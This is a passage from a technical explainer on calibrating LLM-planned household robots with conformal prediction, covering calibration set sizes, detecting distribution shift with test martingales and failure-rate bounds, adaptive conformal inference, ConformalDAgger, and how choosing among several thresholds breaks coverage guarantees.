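| Tasks per home | Time per home | Time for 100 homes | Threshold | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 17 minutes | 29 hours | Highest score | 96.7% |
| 100 | 1 hour | 100 hours | 94th score | 93.1% |
| 400 | 4 hours | 400 hours | 357th score | 89.0% |

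Calibration takes a new owner only seventeen minutes, but a single odd task can then determine how the robot behaves. If one of the 29 requests was a family joke that the LLM didn't understand, and it gave the right action a confidence of 0.02, the robot will keep every option with a confidence of at least 0.02 and ask about nearly everything.

Labeling more tasks reduces the number of questions the robot asks, but so slowly that it may not save time overall. Suppose that going from 29 to 100 tasks saves a household two questions a day, at ten seconds each. It would take about four months to recover the extra 43 minutes of labeling. If going from 100 to 400 also saved two questions a day, it would take a year and a half to recover the extra three hours. These estimates slightly understate the benefit of labeling because they count the time spent answering but not the disruption. Even so,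 around 100 tasks per home seems enough for most purposes.

The larger the fleet, the more likely it is that at least one home gets an unlucky calibration set. With 29 tasks per home, the chance that a given home's threshold falls short of 85% is about 0.9%, but the chance that at least one of 100 homes has such a threshold is about 60%. To reduce the risk for the whole fleet to 1%, the manufacturer would have to use δ = 0.0001 in each home, which raises the minimum from 29 tasks per home to 57.

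### Signs that recalibration is due

The easiest way to tell when a robot needs recalibrating is to keep a change log. The owner records the date of every new LLM, prompt, detector, resident and major piece of furniture, and recalibrates when a change violates the conditions of the written guarantee. This lets the owner recalibrate before the robot has made any mistakes.

A provider may update an LLM on its server without notice, so detecting these changes requires an extra check. The robot can store 20 complete prompts, including the options, and rerun them each week without anyone labeling anything. If the confidences change more than they normally do between two runs, the model has probably changed.

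A resident may gradually start making vaguer requests, and this change won't appear in any log. Detecting such a change without knowing its cause requires labeled tasks, preferably from random audits so that they include the robot's confident actions.

#### Betting against exchangeability

A conformal test martingale is a running bet that the tasks have stopped being exchangeable. *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (2012) credits the first such procedure to Vovk and colleagues in 2003. Whenever a task gets a label, the software ranks the task's score among all the scores so far and turns the rank into a p-value, which is low when the score is unusually high. If the tasks are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, according to a theorem in *Testing exchangeability with martingale for change-point detection* (2018).

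The software starts with an imaginary capital of 1. In a simple version for an 85% target, it doubles the capital when a new score ranks in the top 15% and otherwise multiplies it by 0.824. Without a shift, the average factor is

0.15 × 2 + 0.85 × 0.824 = 1,

so the capital has no tendency to grow on average. A result called Ville's inequality limits the luck involved. The chance that the capital ever reaches C is at most 1/C, so an alarm at 20 has at most a 5% chance of being false, however long the test runs.

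If 30% of new scores start landing in the old top 15%, the capital grows by about 7% per task and reaches 20 after about 42 labeled tasks. (In practice it takes a little longer, because the new scores also join the list used for ranking.)

This simple bet detects a shift more slowly after a period without one, because the capital typically shrinks by 6% per task while nothing changes. After 100 such tasks, it is down to about 0.002, and the same shift then takes about 126 tasks to detect. Restarting at 1 every month avoids the problem, but each restart brings its own 5% risk of a false alarm. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) uses a more sophisticated rule called the Simple Jumper, which starts with a third of the capital on each of three strategies and keeps moving some of it between them.

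In that paper's test on wine quality data, three martingales began to rise sharply soon after the change and reached about 10⁷⁰. They grew fastest with the prediction algorithm whose accuracy had fallen most. This is useful because a robot's owner wants to know about the shifts that cause failures. But labels arrive far too slowly in a home for the martingales to grow that large.

These martingales are attractive mainly because they assume so little. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) points out that the standard change-point statistics make strong assumptions about the data distributions before and after the change, and a household knows neither. A martingale still needs a bet that suits the change to detect it quickly, so *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* builds a more flexible bet. That flexibility was needed on only one of the paper's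 two real data sets.

#### Testing whole environments

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, test directly whether a robot fails too often. They train it so that its failure rate on the training distribution has a proven upper limit, then compare that limit with its failures in n new environments. If the observed rate exceeds the limit by τ, the p-value for "nothing has got worse" is at most

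exp(−2nτ²).

They trained a robot arm to grasp 500 simulated mugs, with a 10% limit on failures, and then gave it bowls. Their tests detected the shift after four bowls in simulation and three on the real arm. They also tried a subtler change, placing real mugs over an increasingly wide area. With ten mugs at each setting, the tests raised an alarm only when the area was half a metre across.

Because Farid and colleagues' tests measure only failures, they don't react to shifts that do no harm. In simulated drone flights, two common detectors that monitor a network's outputs also reacted to irrelevant changes, while these tests didn't. For a conformal planner, the 15% failure limit from calibration could replace the trained limit used in the tests.

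The hard part of recalibrating in a home is detecting each failure. A robot arm can check whether it has lifted a mug by 10 centimetres, but only the resident knows whether the Coke is in the right drawer.

#### How many labeled tasks a test needs

For a promised failure rate of 15% and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the approximate numbers are:

| Failure rate after the shift | Exact binomial test | Test martingale | Farid and colleagues' bound |
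|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 170 | 330 | 600 |
| 30% | 23 | 42 | 67 |
| 50% | 6 | 9 | 13 |

The binomial test calculates how likely so many failures would be if the true rate were 15%. Seven failures in 23 tasks are enough for an alarm. At the sizes in the table, both this test and the bound from Farid and colleagues have only about an even chance of detecting the shift. The martingale's figures are averages, calculated for a bet that suits the shift.

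On these numbers the binomial test looks best, but the owner has to fix the number of tasks in advance. Repeating the test after every task and stopping at the first bad result raises the false alarm rate far above 5%. The martingale allows a check after every task, which is worth the extra labels in a home, where nobody knows when a shift will happen.

Small shifts take much longer to detect than large ones. With two audited tasks a day, the martingale takes three weeks to detect that the failure rate has doubled from 15% to 30%. In that time, the robot does 420 tasks and fails on about 126 of them instead of 63. A rise to 20% would take more than five months to detect.

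Farid and colleagues' method can also be used to show that nothing has got worse, and it returns "unknown" when the evidence is too weak for either conclusion. In a home, the result will usually be "unknown". If the true failure rate is 11% and the limit is 15%, their type of bound needs about 940 tasks to confirm that the rate is below the limit. The owner could compute a new threshold twice with that many labels, so it makes more sense to recalibrate on a schedule than to wait for a conclusive result.

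### A threshold that changes after every task

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, skip the alarm and adjust the error rate continually. The software keeps a working error rate, which it uses in place of ε to compute the next threshold, and updates it after each task:

new working rate = old working rate + γ × (ε − miss)

As before, "miss" is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers the working rate, which raises the threshold and makes the robot ask more often. A success raises the working rate slightly.

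The following run uses the 19 invented scores from the start, a target error rate of 0.15 and a large step size of 0.05:

| Task | Working rate | Threshold | Right action in the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1500 | 0.79 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.1575 | 0.79 | No |
| 3 | 0.1150 | 0.86 | No |
| 4 | 0.0725 | 0.93 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.0800 | 0.93 | No |
| 6 | 0.0375 | Infinite | Yes |
| 7 | 0.0450 | Infinite | Yes |
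| 8 | 0.0525 | 0.93 | … |

After three misses in five tasks, the robot asks about everything for two tasks and then starts to relax.

The guarantee needs no assumption about the tasks at all. Over T tasks, the average failure rate differs from ε by at most

(max(a, 1 − a) + γ) / (Tγ),

where a is the starting working rate. With a = 0.15 and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, this is 171/T. Getting the bound down to five percentage points takes 3,420 tasks, or nearly six months at 20 tasks a day. A step size of 0.05 gets there in 360 tasks, but the threshold then jumps about as it does in the table.

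This guarantee differs from the one on the calibration certificate. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data. A robot that failed every task on Sundays and none on other days would still meet an 85% target.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on stock market volatility with a 90% target. It performed well on all 12 stocks they examined. They displayed results for four stocks on which a fixed error rate had clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. However, the test used market data that gave the right answer every day, which a robot in a household wouldn't have.

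The update requires a record of every miss, so treating silence as success would be dangerous. At a step size of 0.005, each supposed success adds 0.00075 to the working rate. After 200 tasks without feedback from the resident, the rate would have doubled from 0.15 to 0.30. The robot would ask for help less often, make more confident mistakes and receive reports of even fewer of them.

Zhao and colleagues' method, ConformalDAgger, deals with missing feedback by giving more weight to the feedback that does arrive. It is for robots that learn from demonstrations instead of planning with an LLM. The robot asks for help when its range of plausible movements becomes too wide. In a simulated test, a robot learned to carry a cup to one place, and the expert later wanted the cup somewhere else.

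Before the goal moved, the expert was in control about 20% of the time. In the session when it moved, this rose to about 60% with ConformalDAgger, compared with about 30% with EnsembleDAgger, in which the robot asks for help when several trained copies of its policy disagree. The share of the expert's actions outside the predicted range peaked at 40% and settled at 20% with ConformalDAgger, while for the comparison methods it peaked at 100% and settled at 40%. The robot also learned the new goal faster with ConformalDAgger because it had received more corrections.

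When the goal drifted in three smaller moves, the robot asked for noticeably more help with ConformalDAgger than with EnsembleDAgger only at the second move. ConformalDAgger had no clear advantage when only the robot's starting position changed. On a real arm, the robot again asked for much more help when the expert switched from wiping a whiteboard in a straight line to wiping it in a zigzag.

These are good results for a user who wants something new, the hardest change to handle with old labels. But they depend on the expert taking control at random about 20% of the time, even when the robot is confident. A household would have to accept a similar rate of checks, and most people would surely tire of that. A fixed local threshold with occasional audits is easier to live with, while the adaptive update suits homes where tasks keep changing.

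### Recalibrating more than once

Regular recalibration can take little time. Labeling 29 new tasks every month takes about three and a half hours a year, less than labeling 400 tasks in a single session. Each new set could be unrepresentative by chance, so over 12 months there is roughly a 10% chance that at least one threshold gives less than 85% coverage, though that threshold would be replaced the next month.

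The guarantee no longer holds if the owner compares several thresholds and keeps the one that makes the robot ask for help least often. If the owner collects five sets of 19 tasks from the same home and computes the ordinary 85% threshold from each, each threshold has an average coverage of 85%. But the lowest of the five has an average coverage of only about 75%, and there is a 95% chance that its coverage is below 85%. This happens because low thresholds tend to come from sets that happened to contain easy tasks.

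The same thing happens less obviously when an engineer recalibrates until the help rate looks acceptable, or tries five prompts on one calibration set and keeps the one that makes the robot ask the fewest questions.

If nothing has changed between the five sets, the best remedy is to combine them. The 82nd score of the combined 95 tasks gives a valid marginal threshold with much less variation. An owner who wants to choose between five thresholds can divide δ by five. For a total risk of 1%, each set then needs at least 39 tasks instead of 29. With several prompts or LLMs, the engineer can choose one using the existing tasks and then calibrate it on a fresh set.

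Recalibration after an alarm should also use only tasks collected after the alarm, because the failures that set it off are an unusually bad sample and many of the earlier tasks predate the shift. The robot can ask about everything until the new set is complete.
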